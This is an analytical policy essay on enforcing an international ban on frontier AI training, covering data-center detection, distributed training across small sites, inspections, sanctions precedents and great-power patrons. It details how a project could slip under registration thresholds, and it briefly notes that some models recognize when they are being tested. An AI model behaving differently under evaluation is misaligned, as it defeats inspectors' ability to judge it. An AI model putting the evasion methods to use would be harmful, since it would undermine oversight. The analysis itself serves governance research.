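Optimism about detection is reasonable for the entries at the bottom of this table. Daley calls a large frontier training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it requires a lot of chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. A government that wanted to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model within a few months would need tens of thousands of chips, which would be hard to hide in one place.

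The case weakens sharply at about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate this with 10,000 H100s by allowing one kilowatt per chip, but at 1.4 kilowatts it is closer to 7,000. A cluster of 1,000 chips, far smaller than either, can reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The optimists are therefore right about today's largest training runs but not about runs near the limit MIRI wants to enforce, and efficiency gains keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project would need.

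The 10-megawatt figure also rests on one open study, in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that developers aren't hiding their data centers. A developer could put the cooling equipment inside a factory or disguise the site as a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts around the clock, much as a training cluster does. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

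Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search much easier, because the coalition would then have to look only for chips sold before the agreement. But many chips have already been sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could account for much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million untraced, enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips.

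### Training across many small sites

A developer could also split training across several smaller sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections after every step, which takes connections thousands of times faster than home internet. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google DeepMind researchers first published in 2023, needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends out a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The system averages the summaries, and every site continues from the result.

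*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what a determined evader could do by spreading training across multiple sites. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to test MIRI's draft agreement. In the main scenarios, no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which the draft requires registration. The sites communicate over a 100-megabit internet connection, and the evader has about two years.

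The two-year limit is itself a consequence of a halt. A training run that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms or more money. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's agreement these would improve by only 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, so the longest worthwhile run is

1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2.0 years.

At today's rates of progress, the same formula gives four and a half months. The agreement would give a secret project more time by slowing everyone else down.

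The simulator then reduces the raw computation to allow for the inefficiency of working apart:

effective compute = raw FLOP × synchronization × compression × drift

Each factor is below one. The copies lose efficiency because they synchronize less often, because compression makes their updates less precise and, above all, because they diverge as they train on different data. Another factor applies when the evader splits a single copy across several sites. The network keeps about 80 percent of its raw computation with two sites, but only 15 percent in one scenario with 625 sites.

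Small sites also have too little memory for very large models, so an evader has to train a small model for longer than is ideal. The last column below shows how much computation a well-planned run in a single data center would need to produce an equally good model.

| Effective compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
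| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published in April, a month before the full paper, MIRI announced a change to its draft. The old rule measured only how fast a cluster could calculate. An evader could use 50 older A100 chips, which together are about as fast as 16 H100s but hold three times as much memory and therefore a larger model. The new rule also requires registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. According to the April summary, this nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. The May paper puts the cost increase at roughly 50 percent for a 10²⁵ FLOP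 model.

MIRI also argues that informers would expose such a network, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one. This argument is strong against a very large network, but the largest in Rahman's results has 4,706 sites, and the one that breaks MIRI's limit has two, with 16 H100s each. A few trusted people could run those two sites. The new memory rule would not cover them either, since 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

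These results involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the estimate for two sites is much more reliable than the one for thousands. The simulator also assumes that the evader has enough good data and is willing to risk discovery for two years. Outside MIRI, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods make projects harder to detect and to shut down.

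Rahman thinks chip registries and informers would work well against private groups but less well against a state, which can buy chips through front companies and imprison people who talk. Monitoring internet traffic would hardly help against either. A site would need less than 40 megabits per second for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which an ordinary American broadband connection can carry, and it could disguise its traffic pattern.

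### What the chips are doing

Finding a data center does not reveal its purpose. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or predict the weather. Inspectors with access might be able to distinguish training from ordinary use by patterns in power and memory use, but they could not do so from satellite images. A centrifuge plant, by contrast, only enriches uranium, even if the uranium's eventual purpose is in doubt.

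Research is even harder to detect. MIRI's draft would ban some work on better algorithms, and Scher looked for ways to verify such a ban. He cites a study that found researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The other innovations needed more computing power, so a team that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to use more chips.

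Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, including automated code reviews, resident auditors, interviews and sting operations. Twenty are meant for organizations that have declared themselves, for chips that authorities already monitor, or for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight target covert projects, but some of those, such as international search warrants, need the host government's cooperation. Against a country outside the agreement, the coalition would mostly have to rely on informers and spies, which Scher also considers the most promising methods.

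Informers and spies might work fairly well while frontier research depends on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the relevant skills, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of them moved to the same city or stopped publishing. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Informers and spies would have much less to find once AI systems did the research. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure whether governments could verify a research ban at all.

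One of his proposals would help against a team that had made a discovery but lacked the chips to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run on registered clusters, they could look for methods that nobody had published. The team could then use its discovery only on hidden chips.

### Progress without kilograms

Total FLOP, the number of operations that went into a model, is AI's closest equivalent to a quantity of enriched uranium, but it is a poor substitute. Inspectors who know the amount and enrichment of a uranium stockpile can say how many bombs it could yield, but they can't infer a model's capabilities from total FLOP with the same confidence, because capabilities also depend on the data and methods. Outsiders may not even know the total FLOP, which they overestimated for Anthropic's models.

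Inspectors could test a finished model only if they had access to it, which a secret project would not give them. Even with access, the results could mislead them, because some models now recognize when someone is testing them. Seismologists on other continents could detect North Korea's nuclear tests and estimate roughly how powerful the bombs were, but a laboratory could train a dangerous model without any sign outside the building.

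The coalition could still write down a formula for AI breakout time:

breakout time = FLOP still needed ÷ FLOP the project can perform per day

To use it, the coalition would have to know how many chips the project had, how many operations it had already performed and how many it needed in total. The coalition could estimate the number of chips from purchases or electricity use. The total is the main difficulty, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires. Two governments looking at the same data center could disagree in good faith about whether it was a month or a decade from the threshold, and they would have no equivalent of the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure to settle the argument.

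Timing makes all this worse. Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a hidden site. Over a project lasting *m* months,

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.95^m.

Suppose a secret project has a 5 percent chance of being detected each month. A centrifuge plant might take roughly four years to build and start up, which gives a 91 percent chance of detection. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips takes one month, which gives a 5 percent chance, though the preparations would add some months. Rahman's two-year network would face a 71 percent chance. The monthly figure is invented, but at any constant rate a shorter project is less likely to be detected, and AI projects can be much shorter than nuclear ones.

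Late discovery is also less useful for AI than for uranium. Inspectors who find a bomb's worth of uranium can still seal it or ship it away. According to Daley, a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

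### What inspections give away

If satellites and spies are not enough, the coalition needs inspectors on the ground. Countries have accepted inspections for nuclear technology, and *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, explains why they have been harder to agree on for other technologies. It compares technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses or, in an AI agreement, forbidden from permitted ones. Integration is how widely the civilian economy and the armed forces use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and looking closely exposes more secrets when integration is high.

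| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: inspections expose secrets, but outsiders can learn a lot from a distance |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: close inspections are necessary and usually tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: close inspections are necessary but expose too much |

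The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to enter an enrichment plant and take samples to find out which it is making. Few other parts of the economy use these machines. It is a little easier to tell whether a reactor serves a weapons program, because a state that wants plutonium for weapons usually removes the fuel early and needs a separate plant to extract the plutonium. Although reactors generate electricity for millions of people, inspectors can visit one without learning much about the rest of the country.

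AI clusters belong in the lower right, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They studied 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every one in the dead zone. Their evidence is about rivals who agree to limit themselves, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. But a coalition inspecting a third country's data centers would face the same problem, because those centers might serve the country's banks, hospitals, companies and army.

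The underlying difficulty is a trade-off between transparency and security, which Vaynman and Andrew Coe described earlier. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival attack or outcompete that country. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides cannot agree, even if each would prefer a ban that everyone obeyed.

Inspections can reveal too much. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iran raised a similar concern in February 2026, when it told the IAEA that, after the attacks on its nuclear sites, normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Iran may also have something to hide, but a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is.

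Daley applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to each other. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast a country could expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. Better AI would let inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records.

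He expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as it was in 1963, when no seismologist could have said whether the right number of inspections was three or seven.

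Daley's partial solution is monitoring that reveals only what inspectors need to know. For example, a chip might produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. It might eventually reassure a country like the United Arab Emirates that it could admit American and Chinese inspectors without giving away its secrets, but a government that was hiding its chips would not install the equipment.

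## The commercial value of what would be forbidden

Finding a forbidden project is of little use unless the coalition's members will accept the losses that come with stopping it. A ban causes losses for three groups. The target loses the use of the banned goods, or the income from selling them. Companies in the sanctioning countries lose customers and sometimes suppliers. Bystanders lose too, usually through higher prices. The target's loss gives a sanction its force, while the other losses create pressure to weaken it.

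| Banned trade | Target's loss | Loss to companies in sanctioning countries | Bystanders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and parts | Its enrichment program | Little, since few lawful customers want them | Very little |
| Iranian oil | Its main source of foreign currency | Western contracts in Iran | Cheap crude for Chinese refiners; higher prices for everyone |
| North Korean coal | Its largest export | Cheap coal for Chinese buyers | Very little |
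| AI chips and models | Better tools for its companies, hospitals and army | Sales for chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers | Cheaper and better AI services |

Almost nobody except the targets lost money because of the ban on centrifuge parts. When it failed to stop the nuclear programs, governments cut off oil, coal and other ordinary trade as a punishment. They could restore that trade at any time without handing over any nuclear technology. Under an AI ban, the dangerous products would largely be the profitable ones. The chips that train a forbidden model can also run a hospital's software, and customers want more capable models.

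The sums involved are also much larger.

| Trade or investment | Approximate yearly value |
|---|---|
| North Korean coal sold to China, 2016 | $1.2 billion |
| Uranium enrichment, worldwide | $7.5 billion |
| Iranian oil sold to China, 2025 | $33 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue, year to January 2026 | $216 billion |
| Investment planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mostly for AI | $650 billion |

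The enrichment figure assumes 50 million units of separative work at $150 each, and the oil figure assumes 1.4 million barrels a day at $65. The two AI figures overstate the value a ban would destroy, because MIRI's draft would let members keep running existing models and buy chips for monitored data centers. But much of this investment is a bet on better models, and the draft would forbid those above a certain size.

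Governments sometimes accept commercial losses. When Washington left the Iran deal in 2018, Boeing lost orders from Iranian airlines worth almost $20 billion at list prices. But Boeing had thousands of other aircraft on order, while an AI developer told to stop building better models would have no comparable product to sell. MIRI also expects that less cautious companies outside the agreement would undercut those inside it, and that the companies inside would then lobby their own governments against joining.

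### Iranian oil and North Korean coal

After Washington reimposed its oil sanctions in 2018, China's large state companies mostly stopped buying Iranian crude openly. Small independent refineries, known as teapots, took their place. They do little business in the United States, so American sanctions frighten them less. Tankers turned off their transponders, moved cargoes from ship to ship off Malaysia and delivered the oil under another country's name. For several years, roughly 90 percent of Iran's oil exports went to China, according to Gornall (2026), in *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*

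The refineries did this because it was profitable. IranOilGas Network's *Iranian crude supplies to China declined amid U.S. blockade* reports that Iranian Light crude recently sold for about $3 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. A $3 discount would save the buyers about $1.5 billion a year on the 1.4 million barrels a day that China imported from Iran in 2025.

The trade stopped only when the US Navy blocked it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and in April the Navy began a blockade of Iranian shipping. Washington suspended the blockade in June for an interim deal and reimposed it in mid-July. MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026) reports that no Iranian crude then got through the Strait of Hormuz to China for about seven weeks, the first such gap on record. Some had passed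 every month even in 2019 and 2020, when American sanctions were tightest.

| 2026 | Loaded in Iran (barrels a day) | Arriving in China (barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| July | 740,000 | 823,000 |
| August | 220,000–255,000 | 534,000 in the first three weeks |
| September | None visible after September 17 | About 470,000 |

China kept receiving oil because dozens of loaded tankers were already waiting in Asia. Reuters' *Gulf Oil Flows Rise to Average 81% of Pre-war Rate in September* (2026) puts Iran's exports in September at zero. Satellites and ship transponders had still shown no new loading by early November, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026). Some tankers may have loaded undetected, or Iran may have been filling storage tanks or shutting wells.

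In *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argued in late November that the blockade was still working. He pointed out that China was importing about 10 million barrels of crude a day, 2 million less than before the war, and that the drop roughly matched what Iran used to export. The match is looser than he suggests, because the cargo-tracking company Kpler put China's purchases from Iran at only 1.4 million, and other Gulf producers were also exporting less. But he is right that blockading a seller also cuts supply to its buyers.

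The war also hurt bystanders. In November, Iran's neighbors exported 18.4 million barrels of oil a day, about 83 percent of their pre-war average, according to Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026). By then, the International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 147 incidents of damage to ships and 26 deaths. These harms came from the whole war, and sanctions alone would have done far less damage. Yet even the United States found the oil hard to give up. Three weeks into the war, it issued a one-month waiver that let Iran export oil, presumably to hold down prices.

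Even when Iran could ship freely during the interim deal, the refiners bought cheaper crude from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). After the blockade returned, the discount on Iranian Light turned into a premium of about $2, and Gornall reports that Chinese refiners arranged to buy up to 20 million barrels from other suppliers for October and November. A coalition may therefore reduce demand for a banned good more by lowering the price of a legal substitute than by threatening the buyers.

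Iranian oil is an imperfect test of joint US-Chinese enforcement, because China never agreed to stop buying it. China did, however, vote to ban North Korean coal. In 2016, before the full ban, it imported about 22.5 million tonnes. In 2020, the UN's Panel of Experts reported an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by transferring it at sea to Chinese barges. At that rate, the trade had fallen by about three-quarters. That is a real achievement for a policy meant to punish, but a chip ban would fail if it let a quarter of the trade continue.

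Chips would also be much harder to blockade than oil. A supertanker carries 2 million barrels, worth $160 million at $80 a barrel. The same money would buy about 5,000 H100s, which weigh roughly 85 tonnes when installed in servers and would fit in one large cargo plane. The coalition would have to rely on sellers and customs officers, because a navy could not intercept the chips at a strait.

### Chip sales and American policy

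The United States has already struggled to withhold a profitable AI product from its main rival. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, and the administration relented in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

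After months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed that December to allow the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The government arranged to collect its quarter of the revenue as a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington went from blocking a deliberately weakened chip to approving a far stronger one in nine months.

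Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). There is a strategic case for his view, because Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips give less business to Huawei. Critics replied that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power and that every chip would help them catch up. Both arguments concern American advantage and have little bearing on how to stop dangerous AI everywhere.

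Reports after the May 2026 summit in Beijing disagreed about whether China was getting the H200. Some of the confusion arose because an American license, a Chinese import permit and a delivery are separate. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) called the sales uncertain. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, Aidan Powers-Riggs wrote that Washington had approved the sales and Beijing was holding them up. Lizzi Lee explained in the same collection that Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but officials feared becoming dependent on American technology.

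Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licenses in mid-July but deliveries were still negligible. The first shipments arrived in August. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, and that Hong Kong, where most of the licensed chips had to stay, could not power them.

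AsiaOne gives the fullest figures. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of them, and about 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

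These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs about $30,000, sales of $2.4 billion would cover some 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s reached mainland China. Even one company's 10,000 would be more than enough for a training run at MIRI's limit.

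Beijing limited these imports more than Washington did, because it wanted to protect China's own chip industry. Most third parties have no such industry and would have less reason to refuse imports. The H200 sales also came to less than 4 percent of the $68 billion that Nvidia had earned from all customers in the quarter to January 2026. If Nvidia lobbied that hard for one market while it could sell nearly everything it made elsewhere, it would probably resist a worldwide cap on chip production much harder.

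The events of November 2026 show that the industry does not always get its way. The US government issued new chip rules the day before Nvidia announced the halt, though the company gave no reason for it. Huang had resigned the previous week, and Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security. A government could therefore still overrule its chipmakers, but a third party that had watched these reversals would have good reason to wait for another.

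### Nuclear goods also had customers

Nuclear suppliers did have a commercial temptation to sell. In the 1970s, after oil prices rose, many governments planned to build reactors, and Western companies competed fiercely for the orders. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, worth several billion dollars, together with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The plants would have given Brazil both routes to a bomb, enriched uranium and plutonium. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Iran under the Shah planned more than twenty reactors, and a German company began building two at Bushehr.

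The United States objected to the most dangerous of these sales, and its allies suspected that it wanted to protect its own reactor companies. The suppliers settled part of the dispute by negotiating common rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If every exporter withheld reprocessing plants, none would lose an order to a less careful competitor. France announced in 1976 that it would sign no new contracts for such plants, West Germany followed in 1977, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. South Korea had already dropped its plan to buy a French plant under American pressure, and France later withdrew from the one in Pakistan.

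This success shows that competing suppliers can agree to give up sales, which is encouraging for an AI coalition, but the sales they gave up were a small part of their business. Enrichment and reprocessing plants helped to win reactor orders, but the reactors brought in most of the money, and companies could keep selling them under inspection. An AI developer could not as easily remove the dangerous part of its product. It can block some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, but if the danger comes from the model's general ability, removing that ability also removes what customers pay for.

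Nuclear power also proved less important than its promoters had hoped. It supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers points out, and countries without it have several alternatives. Even so, governments protected their nuclear business when they wrote sanctions. Russia was finishing one of the Bushehr reactors when the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Resolution 1737 exempted equipment and fuel for reactors of that type.

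### CoCom

A closer precedent for restricting valuable technology is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies used this informal body from 1950 to 1994 to keep advanced goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Besides weapons and nuclear equipment, it controlled industrial products such as computers and machine tools. Members agreed on which goods to control, and any member could veto another's request to sell them.

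CoCom's members feared the same enemy, and most depended on the United States for protection, advantages that MIRI's coalition would lack. CoCom's members still broke with the United States over trade. In 1957, Britain stopped applying the stricter controls that members had imposed on China. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan gave way within months.

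Secret sales did more direct damage. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba shipped four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with controllers from Norway's Kongsberg. The Soviet navy could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. The contract was worth about $17 million, far less than the United States would have to spend to find quieter submarines. An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sales reported them to CoCom, and the US Congress later punished both manufacturers.

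Despite these leaks, Soviet computing stayed years behind the West. Central planning caused much of the gap, but the embargo probably contributed by making modern equipment and spare parts harder to buy. CoCom is therefore decent evidence that a united group of suppliers can delay a rival's progress in a commercial technology. But its goal was to preserve a lead, so it could succeed even if small amounts of forbidden goods kept getting through.

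CoCom also loosened its limits over time. It rated computers by processing speed, and as faster machines became common in offices, members raised the speed threshold for controls. Companies could then sell older technology while the West kept the newest. MIRI's coalition would have to tighten its limits over time, which would restrict clusters that businesses had used lawfully for years.

### Access in return for restraint

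MIRI would offset these costs by offering members supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters. The NPT contains a similar bargain in Article IV, which recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. In practice, most countries with reactors buy enriched fuel from a few foreign suppliers.

The bargain has worked well for countries that mainly wanted electricity. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates, which now has a major AI program, promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. It then bought four South Korean reactors and arranged fuel supplies from six companies. It got nearly all the benefits of nuclear power without enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are the most dangerous kind.

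Iran had a worse experience. In the 1970s, it lent $1 billion to a French-led enrichment project, Eurodif, and acquired an indirect share of about 10 percent. After the 1979 revolution, the two countries fell out over the investment, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials may have had other motives for enriching at home, but they have cited this real grievance as a reason ever since.

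A country that relied on supervised AI would be more exposed than one that relied on foreign nuclear fuel. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuelings, and its owner can stockpile several years of fuel. The IAEA also keeps a reserve in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. A government that hosts an AI cluster can cut off a foreign user within seconds, and the user cannot store computing power. The host might also learn a good deal from the work it supervised, because countries would use AI across their whole economies. Members could reduce the danger by spreading clusters among several hosts and agreeing in advance on the only grounds for suspension, although spreading the clusters would make them harder to monitor.

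MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT let five states keep nuclear weapons while everyone else renounced them. MIRI's draft would stop the United States and China from building superintelligence too, so other countries that joined would not be giving up something those two kept.

Defenders of suppression can argue that AI's commercial value helps their case, because the countries that control the chips can demand a great deal in return for them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that draws on the political scientist William Norris, lists three conditions for such leverage. The target must need the trade more than the sanctioning state does, it must have no other supplier, and the sanctioning state must ask for little enough that the target will accept. According to the essay, American pressure on China met none of these conditions,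 because US chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm earned more in China than at home, trade moved through other countries, and Beijing would not accept lasting dependence.

Most third parties would be in a weaker position than China. They need Nvidia's chips far more than Nvidia needs any one of them, and if China joined the coalition, they would have nowhere else to buy. Whether they would accept the demand depends on what they thought they were giving up. Suppose AI is worth *V* to a country and supervised access provides a share *s* of that value. If the country left to build its own, it would lose *sV* for a chance *p* of gaining *V*. Ignoring other costs and penalties, leaving pays only if

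p > s.

If access provides 80 percent of the value, the project needs a better than 80 percent chance of success. *V* has dropped out of the condition, so a rise in the value of AI does not by itself make a country more likely to leave. But success might also bring a strategic prize *W*, such as a decisive military advantage. Leaving then pays if

p × (V + W) > s × V.

If *W* is nine times *V*, a chance of just over 8 percent is enough. The coalition could raise that threshold with penalties, and a government that feared losing control of its own AI would put a lower value on *W*. Supervised access could therefore satisfy a country that wanted AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it would do much less to restrain one that believed it could control superintelligence and gain lasting power from it.

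## When the target is a great power's own client

Most of the governments likely to seek lasting power from superintelligence have a patron, a great power that protects or supplies them, which makes them harder to restrain. The patron is often one of the two governments that would enforce the ban.

A client depends on a great power for protection, technology or money and serves some of its interests. An ally has a treaty that promises help in war. A host lets a great power's companies or armed forces operate on its territory, and a proxy does work its patron would rather not do openly. A state can be several of these at once. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an American client that hosts American troops and data centers. If a California company moved banned research to Abu Dhabi with Washington's quiet approval, the UAE would also be a proxy, and Beijing could reasonably call the project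 American cheating.

Iran and North Korea were clients too when their nuclear programs began. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in the 1960s, when the Shah was its partner, and the Soviet Union supplied North Korea's. The 1979 revolution ended Iran's partnership with Washington, but Iran kept the reactor. North Korea still has defense treaties with China, signed in 1961, and with Russia, signed in 2024.

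### The vetoes of 2024 and 2026

China and Russia helped write the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but later began to protect both countries. In March 2024, the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep its Panel of Experts on North Korea for another year. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records that thirteen members voted in favor, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Over the previous fourteen years, the Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously.

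Russia's ambassador said that the sanctions had no end date, hurt ordinary North Koreans and had failed to achieve their aims, and that the Panel had become a weapon of the West. Some of this was fair, since the sanctions had not stopped the nuclear program. The American delegate said Russia cast its veto because the Panel had started to report Russia's own violations, and South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine.

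The same thing happened with Iran on September 17, 2026. The United States proposed extending by a year the panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favor, Somalia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal. This panel had never started work because the UN Secretary-General's proposed experts never won approval.

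In both cases the sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost its independent way to find out who was breaking them. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to monitor the North Korean sanctions in 2024, and France's ambassador has said his country will study how to enforce those on Iran. The team can still collect evidence, but its members are the United States and its partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its reports more easily.

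The change in Russian and Chinese policy had several causes. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* dates the decline in Russian support to 2018, when Washington left the Iran deal, and says this support largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China was calling for sanctions relief for North Korea by 2018, and it signed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran in 2021. North Korea was breaching the resolutions as much in 2017, when Russia voted for the harshest sanctions, as in 2024. The biggest change between those years was Russia's increased need for North Korea.

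An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem through its voting rules. The sanctions on North Korea survived because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto, while the Panel ended because it needed a new vote every year. MIRI's draft would be safer if its Technical Body were permanent and no single government could block the appointment of inspectors. Even then, a patron could use its veto in the Executive Council to stop any response to a damning report about its client.

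### The likely projects and their patrons

The UAE has the most ambitious plans of any likely third party. Its national security adviser chairs its main AI company, G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after G42 had agreed to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) describes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle that is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s. They could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about an hour, and 10²⁶ FLOP in four days.

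Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, plans to have 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. In November 2025, Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to HUMAIN and the UAE's G42. Soliman counts plans for 8 to 10 gigawatts across the Gulf, and he found no sign that governments had abandoned them after Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in March 2026. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "all in on American tech".

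France and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States and more bargaining power. The largest shareholder in France's Mistral since 2025 has been ASML, the Dutch company that makes every EUV machine. A coalition that closed Mistral would therefore hurt a company whose help it needed to control chips. South Korea is paying domestic teams to develop a national model, and in October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies. Two of those companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

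China has more partners but fewer rich ones. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026. Most of these countries are probably customers for Chinese models and equipment and could not train a frontier model alone.

| Candidate | Relationship | What the patron could withhold | Why the patron might protect it |
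|---|---|---|---|
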